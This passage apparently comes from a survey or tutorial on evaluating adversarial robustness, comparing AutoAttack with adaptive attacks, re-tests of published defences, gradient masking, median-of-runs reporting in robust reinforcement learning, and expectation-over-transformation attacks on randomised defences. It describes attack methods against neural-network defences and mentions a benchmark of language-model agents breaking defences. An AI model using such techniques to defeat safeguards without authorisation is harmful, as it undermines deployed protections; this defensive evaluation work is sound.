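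Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image of another class and searched for a permitted change that gave the attacked image the same logits. If *z*(*x*′) are the logits of the altered image and *z*(*xₜ*) those of the ordinary image, the attack minimises

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

The altered image then gets neither unusually high nor unusually low confidence. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images from the attack's simpler version. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. The original evaluation had averaged over noise too, but with an ordinary PGD objective, which still produced overconfident images.

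The third example is k-Winners-Take-All, the defence by Xiao and colleagues discussed above. Each layer of the network keeps only its *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between flat stretches. This deliberately masks the gradient, which gives no useful direction at any one point. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope from 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. For a network that also had adversarial training, this attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Here too, the added defence had ruined the robustness that adversarial training normally gives.

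### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein drew a different lesson from the failures. They observed that even authors who tried to follow the published guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation, and blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defence. AutoAttack is their attempt at one. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | What it does | Fixed budget per image |
|---|---|---|
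| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the usual training loss, aiming for any wrong label | One run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Aims for one wrong label at a time | 9 labels, 100 iterations each |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a given wrong label | 9 labels, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

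The nine target labels are the wrong classes that score highest on the original image. An image that is still classified correctly after every attack has been through 1,900 iterations of gradient-based attack and 5,000 queries. FAB has no fixed perturbation budget, so its result counts only if the change it finds is within ε. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version because the untargeted one computes a gradient for every class at each iteration, which takes too much computation for data sets with many classes.

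AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. This helps mainly because each attack fails badly on some networks, but the attacks rarely fail on the same ones. These four examples show accuracy under each attack separately and under all four together.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
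| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Jang and colleagues, MNIST | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have ranked the first network second in the table for robustness, although it has none. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best of the four on the same network. The largest shortfall was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted DLR. Targeted DLR is the safest attack to use alone, but its largest shortfall is still bigger than most of the differences between published defences.

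The smaller benefit comes from combining attacks that are about equally strong but succeed on different images. On Wang and Zhang's network, FAB and targeted DLR each reduce robust accuracy to a little over 29%, and together with the other attacks they reduce it to 26.93%.

### What happened to 49 networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers at recent conferences. They used the original networks if these were public or the papers' authors supplied them, and otherwise retrained the models from those authors' code.

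Forty-nine of the networks had no internal randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the reported 52.81%, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

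Most of the drops were small. Across the 46 networks in Croce and Hein's main table, the median drop in robust accuracy was 3.9 points, while a few very large drops raised the mean to 9.8. The largest was for an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues, which fell from 64.25% to zero. Some papers had reported results on only part of the test set, so a drop of 2 or 3 points may partly be sampling error. But sampling error alone would have raised about half the figures, and only one rose.

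The large drops often have an identifiable cause. The next table compares the claimed accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences with their accuracy under increasingly suitable versions of Auto-PGD, and includes the network by Mądry and colleagues for reference.

| Defence | Claimed | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
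| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

All four claimed accuracies are within 4 points of the accuracy under a cross-entropy attack. Changing the loss to DLR lowers accuracy by another 8 to 33 points. Some of that drop may come from extra restarts, since the untargeted DLR attack used five and the cross-entropy attack was run only once. Targeting the wrong labels one at a time lowers accuracy by a further 7 to 12 points, and FAB and Square Attack together lower it by less than 3. A good loss and targeted attacks would therefore have been enough to find almost the whole gap.

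The drops also reversed the ranking. All four defences had been reported as at least 10 points more robust than the network by Mądry and colleagues, but were at least 7 points less robust when retested. Someone choosing by published figures would have picked Zhang and Xu's defence over one by Carmon and colleagues, which was reported at 62.5%. Under AutoAttack, the latter scored 59.53%, the best result on CIFAR-10 in the comparison.

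### The case for a standard suite and the case for adaptive attacks

A fixed suite removes a conflict of interest. Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attack settings themselves, and a badly chosen step size or loss makes their result look better. Even honest researchers have less reason to keep looking for a stronger attack once the figure is good. With AutoAttack, they have nothing to tune. Croce and Hein describe it as "user-independent" and point out that it needs about as much computation as the original papers used on average.

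A fixed suite also makes results comparable across papers and years. The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 under AutoAttack was 59.53% in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison and 65.88% among the defences that Liu and colleagues tested in 2022. RobustBench's leading model scored 73.71% in April 2026. If each paper had used its own attack, nobody could tell how much of that increase came from better defences and how much from weaker tests.

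The central claim of Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, is that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. *The Odds are Odd*, for example, uses a detector that checks how the scores react to noise. AutoAttack's attacks try to change the label, and none of them accounts for such a detector. Croce and Hein also had to adapt AutoAttack when they tested randomised defences. They left out FAB and modified the other three attacks, so it was no longer quite the same fixed suite.

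k-Winners-Take-All shows how much a suite can miss on a defence that it does handle in principle. AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, while the adaptive attack left 0.16%. The comparison is not exact, because Croce and Hein list a claim of 52.4% for their network and Tramèr and colleagues one of 50.0% for theirs, so the two groups may have tested different trained networks. At least part of what AutoAttack missed was due to its fixed budget, since a longer run of Square Attack alone had brought accuracy down to 8.0%.

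Researchers can also tune a defence to a suite of attacks that they know in advance. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, and they liken it to evaluating a model on test data. By the same analogy, researchers who run AutoAttack on every draft of a defence and keep the draft with the best score are training on their test data. Some of the improvement may then come from features that happen to defeat those four attacks. The final score would not reveal this, so checking for it requires a new attack on the finished defence.

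The thirteen broken defences are also evidence against relying on adaptive attacks alone. Almost all the researchers who proposed them had run what they considered an adaptive attack, but the results did not hold. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues worked because experienced attackers read the code, formed a hypothesis about the weak point and revised it after each failure. Requiring every paper to include an adaptive attack cannot guarantee that kind of effort, whereas anyone can run AutoAttack.

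In practice, the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack. An evaluator can run AutoAttack first, then an adaptive attack designed for the defence, and keep the worst result for each image. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is enough to show with little effort that the defence is weak, but if accuracy is high, the evaluator still has to run the adaptive attack.

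### Later attacks and recent re-tests

Stronger general attacks have mostly not lowered AutoAttack's figures by much, which suggests that it leaves few errors undiscovered on ordinary defences. The attack by Liu and colleagues, which stops early on hard images and learns better starting points, beat AutoAttack on all 47 networks they tested, 35 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. The average gain was 0.1 points, and the largest was 0.46. These small gains are reassuring for adversarially trained networks, which make up most of the list. The evidence is weaker than the number of networks might suggest, though, because the new attack also follows gradients and may miss the same errors.

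An attack built for one model can lower its score much further. The attack that knocked MeanSparse out of first place on RobustBench lowered its AutoAttack figure by 2.2 points, more than twenty times the average reduction Liu and colleagues achieved. RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its standard test and publishes such lower figures beside the standard one.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of the field combined with a testing framework, collects several more recent challenges. One is Margin Decomposition, an attack by Ma, Jiang and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It addresses a problem called imbalanced gradients. A loss such as CW has two parts, one that raises a wrong class's score and one that lowers the correct class's score. If the gradient of one part is much larger, the attack follows it and the other part has little effect. Margin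 Decomposition treats the parts separately. The count of 16 wins does not show how far the figures fell, and the gains can be tiny, as with Liu and colleagues' 47 wins.

Two re-tests from 2025 examined whole families of defences. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES, one of the most widely used forms of adversarial training, under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. Kassis and colleagues found that diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input, loses its apparent robustness when the attacker computes the gradients correctly. Similar problems had affected earlier defences. PixelDefend, for example, also purified images with a generative model and also considered an attack through the whole process impractical.

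Language models may eventually weaken the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and other researchers in which language-model agents try to break defences on their own. Some tasks use real research code, while others are simplified exercises, similar to security competitions, that remove the obstacles of real code. The agent that did best on the exercises solved 75% of them but only 13% of the real-code tasks. A stronger model solved 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real-code tasks. These results are more than a year old, so current agents may do considerably better. Even a 21% success rate would be useful to an evaluator, because one successful attack is enough to refute a claim. An agent's failure, however, would be very weak evidence for a defence.

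### How the re-testers chose their defences

Comparing failure rates across the three re-evaluations is misleading because the rates count different things. In one, seven of nine defences (78%) relied on masked gradients. In another, adaptive attacks defeated all thirteen defences (100%). In the third, 13 of 49 networks (27%) lost more than 10 points. Croce and Hein also counted networks rather than defences, and several of the papers they tested contributed more than one network.

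The samples also differ. Athalye and colleagues covered every defence of a certain kind at one conference, so their 78% is exact for that group, but they left out defences with proofs, which are much less likely to fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose for variety, taking only one defence when two rested on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. This favours unusual designs over the many variants of adversarial training, and those variants tend to hold up better. Because the thirteen defences were not a random sample, their 13 failures do not support the conclusion a random sample would have allowed, that the failure rate among all such defences is above 79% with 95% confidence.

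Smaller re-tests are more biased towards large falls, because people tend to re-test results that look suspicious. Pintor and colleagues picked mostly defences whose evaluations other researchers had already shown to be misleading. A re-test that confirms the original figure is also less interesting to publish, so some may never appear. Selection can also make the falls look too small. Croce and Hein could not test some defences because their authors did not reply or could provide neither the network nor the code, and those defences may have been worse than the ones in the table.

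Some reports of these drops contain errors. Liu and colleagues list a published accuracy of 79.67% for the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, and a drop of 39.84 points. But 79.67% is Croce and Hein's cross-entropy result. The published claim was 43.17%, which makes the drop 3.3 points. Talluri writes that Croce and Hein found overestimates of more than 10 points in most cases, but they found them in 13 of 49. Estimating the error rate of the whole literature would require a random sample of published defences, including those without released code, and none of the three groups drew one.

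## What does the median of many training runs show, and what can it hide?

Most of the re-tests above attacked one network for each defence, but a claim about a training method needs a summary over training runs, which is the outermost step of the nested formula. The choice of summary matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, because two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different agents.

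The reinforcement-learning experiments below use four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. An agent controls the robot's joints and earns reward mainly by moving forward. Researchers report the average total reward per episode (one attempt) under attack, because these tasks have no correct labels from which to calculate robust accuracy.

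### Attacks on an agent's observations

At each step, the agent reads a list of numbers describing the robot's state (111 numbers for Ant) and chooses an action. The attacker can falsify these numbers but cannot change the robot's actual state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change each number, measured on a normalised scale.

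In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared six attacks on agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with SA-PPO. SA-PPO, from the 2020 paper, penalises an agent for changing its action when its observation changes slightly. The table gives average rewards on Ant with a budget of 0.15.

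| Attack | How it chooses the false observation | PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random | Adds random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Critic | Uses the value estimate from the agent's own training | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| MAD | Changes the agent's action as much as possible | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Snooping | Runs MAD on an imitation of the agent | 3,668 | 4,079 |
| Robust Sarsa | Steers the agent to actions with low estimated future reward | 268 | 3,412 |
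| Learned adversary | Follows a strategy trained to minimise total reward | −872 | 2,511 |

The critic attack is weak here because PPO's critic only estimates how good a situation is. The attack searches for an observation that describes a bad situation, but the action the agent takes in response may be harmless in the real one. Robust Sarsa avoids this problem by using the trained agent's behavior to learn a new estimate of the future reward that follows each action.

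That estimate assumes that the agent will see true observations from the next step onwards. A learned adversary plans for an attack that continues through the whole episode. It is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, and each step of its training works like this:

1. The adversary sees the true state and outputs a change to each number.
2. The software clips the changes to the budget and passes the false observation to the agent.
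3. The agent acts on it, and the robot moves from its true position.
4. If the agent earns a reward of *r*, the adversary earns −*r*.

The agent's parameters stay fixed, so the adversary can treat the agent as part of the environment and doesn't need its gradients. This method finds the best possible attack in a small grid world, where exact calculation is possible. With neural networks it only approximates that attack, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks. Robust Sarsa was still the strongest attack on 5 of the 28 agents in their full results.

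On Ant, the learned adversary made the ordinary PPO agent walk backwards, which explains its negative reward. It cut the robustly trained SA-PPO agent's reward to 2,511, compared with 3,412 under Robust Sarsa, the strongest of the earlier attacks. An evaluation that stopped at Robust Sarsa would have overstated SA-PPO's reward under attack by at least 900 points.

These rewards vary from episode to episode, which complicates the rule that an evaluator should keep the attacker's best result. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries for each agent, with different settings, and reported the lowest average reward. Each average comes from 50 episodes. The average of 2,511 has a standard deviation of 1,117 between episodes, which gives a standard error of 158. If 150 adversaries were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would be about 410 points too low through luck. The Robust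 Sarsa figure, the lowest of 30, has a similar bias, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap between the two attacks. An evaluator can remove the bias by running the winning adversary again on fresh episodes.

The 2020 and 2021 papers both list an SA-PPO agent on Walker2d with a reward of 4,487 without attack and a standard deviation of 61, at the same budget of 0.05. Because these figures match, the two may be the same agent. In 2020, a combination of Robust Sarsa and MAD reduced the reward to 2,076, but in 2021 the learned adversary reduced it only to 2,908. If they are the same agent, the later and supposedly stronger set of attacks missed the worst case by more than 800 points.

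### The median of 21 agents

Because results vary so much between runs, Zhang and colleagues report the agent with median robustness for each training method:

1. They train 21 agents with identical settings and different random seeds.
2. They attack all 21 with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and score each agent by its lowest reward under these four attacks.
3. They rank the agents by this score and select the 11th.
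4. They attack the selected agent with the learned adversaries as well, and report its lowest reward under all six attacks.

Reporting the median agent keeps the result from depending on one lucky seed. Anyone who repeats the training once has roughly an even chance of getting an agent that does at least as well under the four ranking attacks.

The reported reward may not be the median worst case over 21 agents, because only one agent faces the learned adversaries. An agent that ranks 11th under four attacks could rank 5th or 17th under six. On Hopper, the ranking of methods also changes when the learned adversaries are included. ATLA-PPO, which trains an agent together with a learned adversary, scores 1,679 under the four ranking attacks, and SA-PPO scores 1,130. With the learned adversaries included, ATLA-PPO scores 976 and SA-PPO scores 1,076. Attacking every agent at full strength would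 solve the problem, but it would take 2,100 to 4,200 learned adversaries per method instead of 100 to 200.

The ± values in the published table are also easy to misread as variation across training runs. SA-PPO's result on HalfCheetah is 3,028 ± 23, where 23 is the standard deviation over 50 episodes of the selected agent. The small deviation shows that this agent performs consistently under that attack. It doesn't measure how much the agents differ from each other, and the other 20 might have scored anywhere from 500 to 3,500.

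Reporting the median still leaves some selection bias. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 SA-PPO agents for each value they tried of κ, which sets the strength of the method's penalty, and kept the value whose median agent did best under attack. Suppose six values were equally good and the results were normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of the six medians would then be about 0.34σ too high on average. This bias is small compared with that from picking the best single agent out of 21, which would average 1.89σ above the mean.

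### How precise is a median?

A median resists outliers, as in the earlier example of five image distances, but it is noisier than a mean when there are none. For *n* runs with normally distributed results, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{mean}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{median}}\approx\frac{1.25\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

With 21 runs these are 0.22σ and 0.27σ, so the median of 21 runs is about as precise as the mean of 14.

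A confidence interval for the median needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each independent run has a 50% chance of landing below the method's true median, like a coin toss. Sort the *n* results. The interval from the *j*-th lowest to the *j*-th highest misses the true median only if fewer than *j* runs land on one side of it, so the interval's coverage is

$$1-\frac{2}{2^{n}}\sum_{k=0}^{j-1}\binom{n}{k}$$

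With 21 runs and *j* = 6, the sum is 27,896 and 2²¹ is 2,097,152, so the interval from the 6th to the 16th value covers the true median 97% of the time. By a common definition, the 6th and 16th of 21 values are the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the box in a box plot of 21 runs is a 97% interval for the median.

The range from the lowest to the highest result covers the true median only 75% of the time with three runs and 94% with five. It takes at least six runs to reach 95%.

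An interval for the median does not predict the next run's result. If 21 earlier results are ranked, a new run has only a 45% chance of falling between the 6th and 16th, and a 1 in 22 chance (about 4.5%) of doing worse than all 21.

### Means, percentiles and the interquartile mean

Many papers report a mean over training runs with either a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary, and it does not shrink as runs are added. The standard error describes the uncertainty in the mean and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If a table prints only "±", readers can't tell which one it reports. With very few runs, both are imprecise estimates. The CIFAR-10 result of 46.95 ± 0.54% mentioned earlier comes from three training seeds. If 0.54 is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the mean is as wide as ±1.3 points because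 three results give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Percentiles show more of the distribution than the median alone. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with PPO and 15 with SA-PPO for each robot and attacked all of them. Their box plots give the median, quartiles and extremes of the rewards, which show that SA-PPO's advantage is not due to one good seed. They also plotted the median and quartiles throughout training. For another algorithm, DDPG, they tabulated the agent with the median reward out of 11 and added box plots for all 11. The 2021 protocol takes each median over more runs, but its tables don't show the spread between runs.

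The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median that drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For normally distributed results, it needs about 20% more runs than the mean to reach the same precision, while the median needs 57% more. It resists outliers as long as they make up less than a quarter of the results at either end.

Readers have to check what an interquartile mean covers, because it may not cover multiple training runs. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports it over 1,000 episodes of one selected agent, with 50 episodes for each of 20 seeds. These seeds vary the test episodes, not the training.

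An interquartile mean over episodes can also hide failures. Suppose an attack makes a robot fall immediately in 200 of 1,000 episodes, for a reward of 0, and the robot earns 5,000 in the other 800. The mean is 4,000, but the interquartile mean is 5,000, as if the attack had done nothing. The standard deviation is 2,000. Under attack on Walker2d, one agent in the 2026 paper has an interquartile mean of 4,849 and a standard deviation of 2,002. Frequent falls could produce those figures, but so could other patterns. The plain mean, or the share of episodes that end in a fall, would show whether the agent fell often. An evaluator who looks for the strongest attacker by comparing interquartile means may also overlook one that makes the robot fall in a fifth of episodes.

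### Reporting the best agent

Andam and colleagues use a much larger set of attacks than earlier work, with 2,328 trained attackers for each method and robot. But they choose which agent to report in a way that favours high scores. From a sweep over training settings, they keep the agents that earn good rewards when nobody attacks them. They test those against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and discard the ones that do badly. They then run the full set of attacks on the rest and publish the results of the agent that did best.

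When researchers report only their best agent, part of the result reflects how many agents they tried. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of five agents scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the method's mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of 100 about 2.5. Training more agents therefore improves the published figure even if the method stays the same.

Picking the best agent also favours methods whose results vary widely. Suppose agents trained with method X have an average reward of 3,000 under attack, with a standard deviation of 300, while those trained with method Y have an average of 2,800 and a standard deviation of 900. Comparing medians would correctly show that a typical agent from X is better. But the best of ten agents would average about 3,460 for X and 4,190 for Y.

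The 2026 paper proposes RaC-SA, a method that limits how much reward an agent may lose under attack. Its results depend heavily on one setting, the tolerated loss. The table gives rewards under the Robust Sarsa attack.

| Robot | 10% tolerated | 20% tolerated | 50% tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |

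The main results use the best setting for each robot: 50% for HalfCheetah, 20% for Hopper and 10% for Walker2d. Using the HalfCheetah setting for Walker2d would give 1,679 instead of 4,858. Andam and colleagues publish this comparison and name 20% as the most consistent choice.

Selection also affects the baseline. In the same paper, the agent trained with the SA-PPO penalty earns a reward of 401 on Walker2d under the strongest attack, and RaC-SA earns 3,866. The median SA-PPO agent in the 2021 paper earned 2,908 at the same budget. The two papers use different attackers, training settings and selection rules, so their figures are not directly comparable. But with one agent per method, a reader cannot tell how much of the 3,465-point improvement comes from the method rather than the particular agents.

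Picking the best agent is reasonable for someone who wants to use it. A company can train 50 agents, deploy the best one and quote its score, provided it measures that score again with fresh episodes and newly trained attackers. The agent may have come first partly by luck, and only a real advantage over the other agents will show up again in the second measurement. It is a mistake, though, to present the selected agent's score as typical of the training method.

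A practical reason to report only one agent is that attacking more takes a lot of computation. The full attack takes about 1,382 hours of processor time per agent, so attacking 21 agents would take about 29,000 hours for each method on each robot.

### When runs fall into two groups

A median describes a typical run well when the results cluster around one value. Sometimes they form two clusters instead. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found this in image classifiers trained with TRADES. The method minimises

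$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output probabilities from those for the unaltered image, and β sets the weight of this second term.

Li and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds for each setting on CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255. They counted a network as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD with ten iterations (PGD-10) than under the gradient-free Square Attack. The table shows how many of the ten networks were masked at a learning rate of 0.1. Batch size is the number of images the network processes before each update.

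| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the default setting, with β = 3 and a batch size of 256, seven of the ten networks were masked. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the masking rate, with a 95% interval from 35% to 93%. The rate also depends on training details such as the learning rate, which these runs kept constant but many researchers reduce during training. When Li and colleagues reduced it, none of three networks was masked at β = 3, but all three were at β = 1. Zero in three is weak evidence that masking is rare in that setting, since it would happen 5% of the time even if 63% of runs were masked.

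They compare two networks from the default setting in detail. The regular one has an accuracy of 24.4% under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The masked one has 28.7% and 10.4%, so it looks better under the weak test and is about half as accurate under the strong one. Suppose that every regular run gives the first pair of values and every masked run the second. The summaries of ten runs are then:

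| Masked runs | PGD-10 mean | PGD-10 median | AutoAttack mean | AutoAttack median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 24.4% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| 3 of 10 | 25.7% | 24.4% | 17.3% | 20.3% |
| 7 of 10 | 27.4% | 28.7% | 13.4% | 10.4% |

With three masked runs, the median under AutoAttack is 20.3%, the same as if no run were masked. The mean falls by 3 points to 17.3%, which reveals a change, but no run has an accuracy near that value. With seven masked runs, the median is 10.4% and hides the three good networks. Going from four to six masked runs lowers the median by almost 10 points but the mean by only 2.

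More runs make the median a more precise estimate of what a typical run achieves, but they also make a reader who sees only the median less likely to learn that some runs fail because of gradient masking. If the true rate of masking is 30%, the median of three runs will come from a masked network about 22% of the time, and the median of 21 runs less than 3% of the time.

The masked network in this example is somewhat worse than the average masked network. Over several runs, masked networks averaged 12.9% under AutoAttack, with a spread of 3.4 points, and regular ones averaged 20.1%. With those averages, the mean of ten runs, seven of them masked, would be 15.1% instead of 13.4%. The two groups are still far apart, and a single median also does not show the wide spread among masked networks.

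PGD-10 results show the wrong direction of change as well as the wrong size. As the number of masked runs rises from zero to seven, the mean and the median under PGD-10 both go up. Researchers who tuned β by PGD-10 alone could therefore choose a setting that makes masking more common. If they published whichever of ten networks scored best under PGD-10, they would pick a masked one whenever any of the ten was masked. The median-agent protocol carries a related risk because it ranks runs by a weak attack, which may put them in the wrong order, and tests only the selected run with a strong one.

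### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers also select which version of the network to keep from each run. They save a checkpoint after every epoch, or pass through the training images, and keep the one that scores best on a validation test. Li and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and used PGD-10 as that test.

Selecting the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy can favour masked checkpoints. Suppose a network has 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack at epoch 95, then becomes masked and has 28.7% and 10.4% at epoch 150. The rule selects epoch 150, although accuracy under AutoAttack was about twice as high at epoch 95. Masking can also end by itself during training. In one run the network recovered at epoch 142, but a rule based on PGD-10 could still select a checkpoint from before the recovery. The seven masked networks in ten are therefore a result of TRADES combined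 with this selection rule, and a better rule might have found unmasked checkpoints in some of those runs.

Li and colleagues detect masking during training with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It estimates how much further an attack could still raise the loss if the current gradient held throughout the permitted region:

$$\text{FOSC}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle$$

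Here *x⁰* is the original image, *xᵏ* is the altered image after *k* iterations and *g* is the gradient of the loss at *xᵏ*. For example, a single colour value might have a budget of 8 levels and a gradient of 0.5 per level. If the attack has already raised the value by 8, FOSC is 4 − 4 = 0, and the attack cannot increase the loss any further within the budget. If the attack has lowered it by 8, FOSC is 4 + 4 = 8, because the gradient points towards the opposite edge of the budget. High FOSC values mean that PGD is failing to converge.

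Their remedy excludes checkpoints with a high FOSC. When FOSC exceeds a threshold, it also adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which pushes the network out of the masked state. On the same seeds as the masked runs, the remedy raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost the same as for regular runs.

FOSC would miss some other forms of masking. If the gradient is exactly zero, both terms of FOSC are zero and the attack appears to have converged. Running a gradient-free attack on a few hundred validation images would cover that case too, but it takes longer than a check that reuses gradients PGD has already computed.

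### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can also produce two very different groups of runs. Researchers use it because FGSM needs only one gradient per image, which makes training much faster than with PGD. But some runs undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly learns to defeat only the single-step attack, the form of masking mentioned earlier. Its accuracy under FGSM then stays high or even rises, while its accuracy under PGD collapses, often to nearly zero.

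Suppose five runs have robust accuracies of 46%, 45%, 45%, 44% and 0%. The median is 45% and the mean is 36%. The median doesn't reveal that anyone who trains a network once with this method has perhaps a one-in-five chance of getting a useless one. Five runs are also too few to reliably reveal the problem. If each run has a one-in-five chance of collapsing, all five will succeed about a third of the time.

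Checkpoint selection works differently here than in the TRADES example. PGD exposes the collapse, so a researcher who validates with PGD will keep a checkpoint from before it happened. Validating with FGSM, the attack used in training, would favour the collapsed network. In both cases, the validation attack must be one that the network has not learned to defeat during training.

### Which figures to publish

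The most useful thing to publish is the score of every run, each computed as a worst case over the full set of attacks. Ten or 21 numbers fit in one line of an appendix or a small dot plot. They let readers see separate groups and calculate any summary they prefer. A short table can then include:

- **The number of runs** and the rule for choosing among them, including runs that the researchers discarded and settings they tried.
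- **The median with its interval**, such as the 6th to 16th of 21 values. If the results form one cluster, the mean and standard deviation are a good alternative.
- **The lowest run.** For a user who trains only once, this shows how badly things can go.
- **The number of failed runs**, with the criterion for failure fixed in advance. "Seven of ten networks masked" is more informative than any average of the ten.
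- **The source of each ± value**: episodes, test images or training runs.

If attacking every run at full strength takes too much computation, researchers can use attacks that need less computation on all of them, including one that needs no gradients, and use the strongest attacks only on several runs from across the ranking. Those runs should include the lowest and the highest. An unusually high score under PGD may belong to the best network or to one with masked gradients.

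## How should a defence that is itself random be scored?

Suppose a defence shifts each image by a few random pixels before classifying it. An attacker's change may fool the network when the image moves left but not when it moves right, so the same altered image can be misclassified on one trial and classified correctly on the next. This randomness affects both the attack and the scoring rule.

### Expectation over transformation

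Stochastic gradients mislead an attack because each one fits only a single set of random numbers. The remedy, averaging over many draws, is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker tries to raise the expected loss over all draws, and estimates its gradient from *N* of them:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(x,\omega_j),\,y\big)$$

Here ω*ⱼ* is the *j*-th set of random numbers. One iteration of PGD with EOT goes like this:

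1. The attack runs the current image through the defence *N* times, with fresh random numbers each time.
2. It computes a gradient for each pass and averages them.
3. It takes one step in the direction given by the signs of the average, then projects the image back into the permitted region.

PGD uses only the signs of the average gradient, so the average has to be precise enough to get them right. Suppose the true average gradient for one colour value is 0.1, and the gradients from single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging ten draws raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 draws raises it to 98%.

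A paper therefore also has to report the number of draws its attack uses. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; not the Liu and colleagues whose attack abandons hard images) tested two attacks on DiffPure, a randomised defence explained below. Both can be described as "PGD-20" because they run 20 iterations of PGD, but DiffPure's accuracy was 69.04% with one draw per iteration and 55.96% with ten.

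Ten draws may still be too few. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) computed the averaged gradient 20 times for one image and measured how far the results differed. The differences shrank as the number of draws rose to about 64, then levelled off. Earlier papers had typically used 10 to 20 draws. More draws take more computation. With 128 draws, one iteration against DiffPure takes about 53 seconds, so 100 iterations take almost an hour and a half per image.

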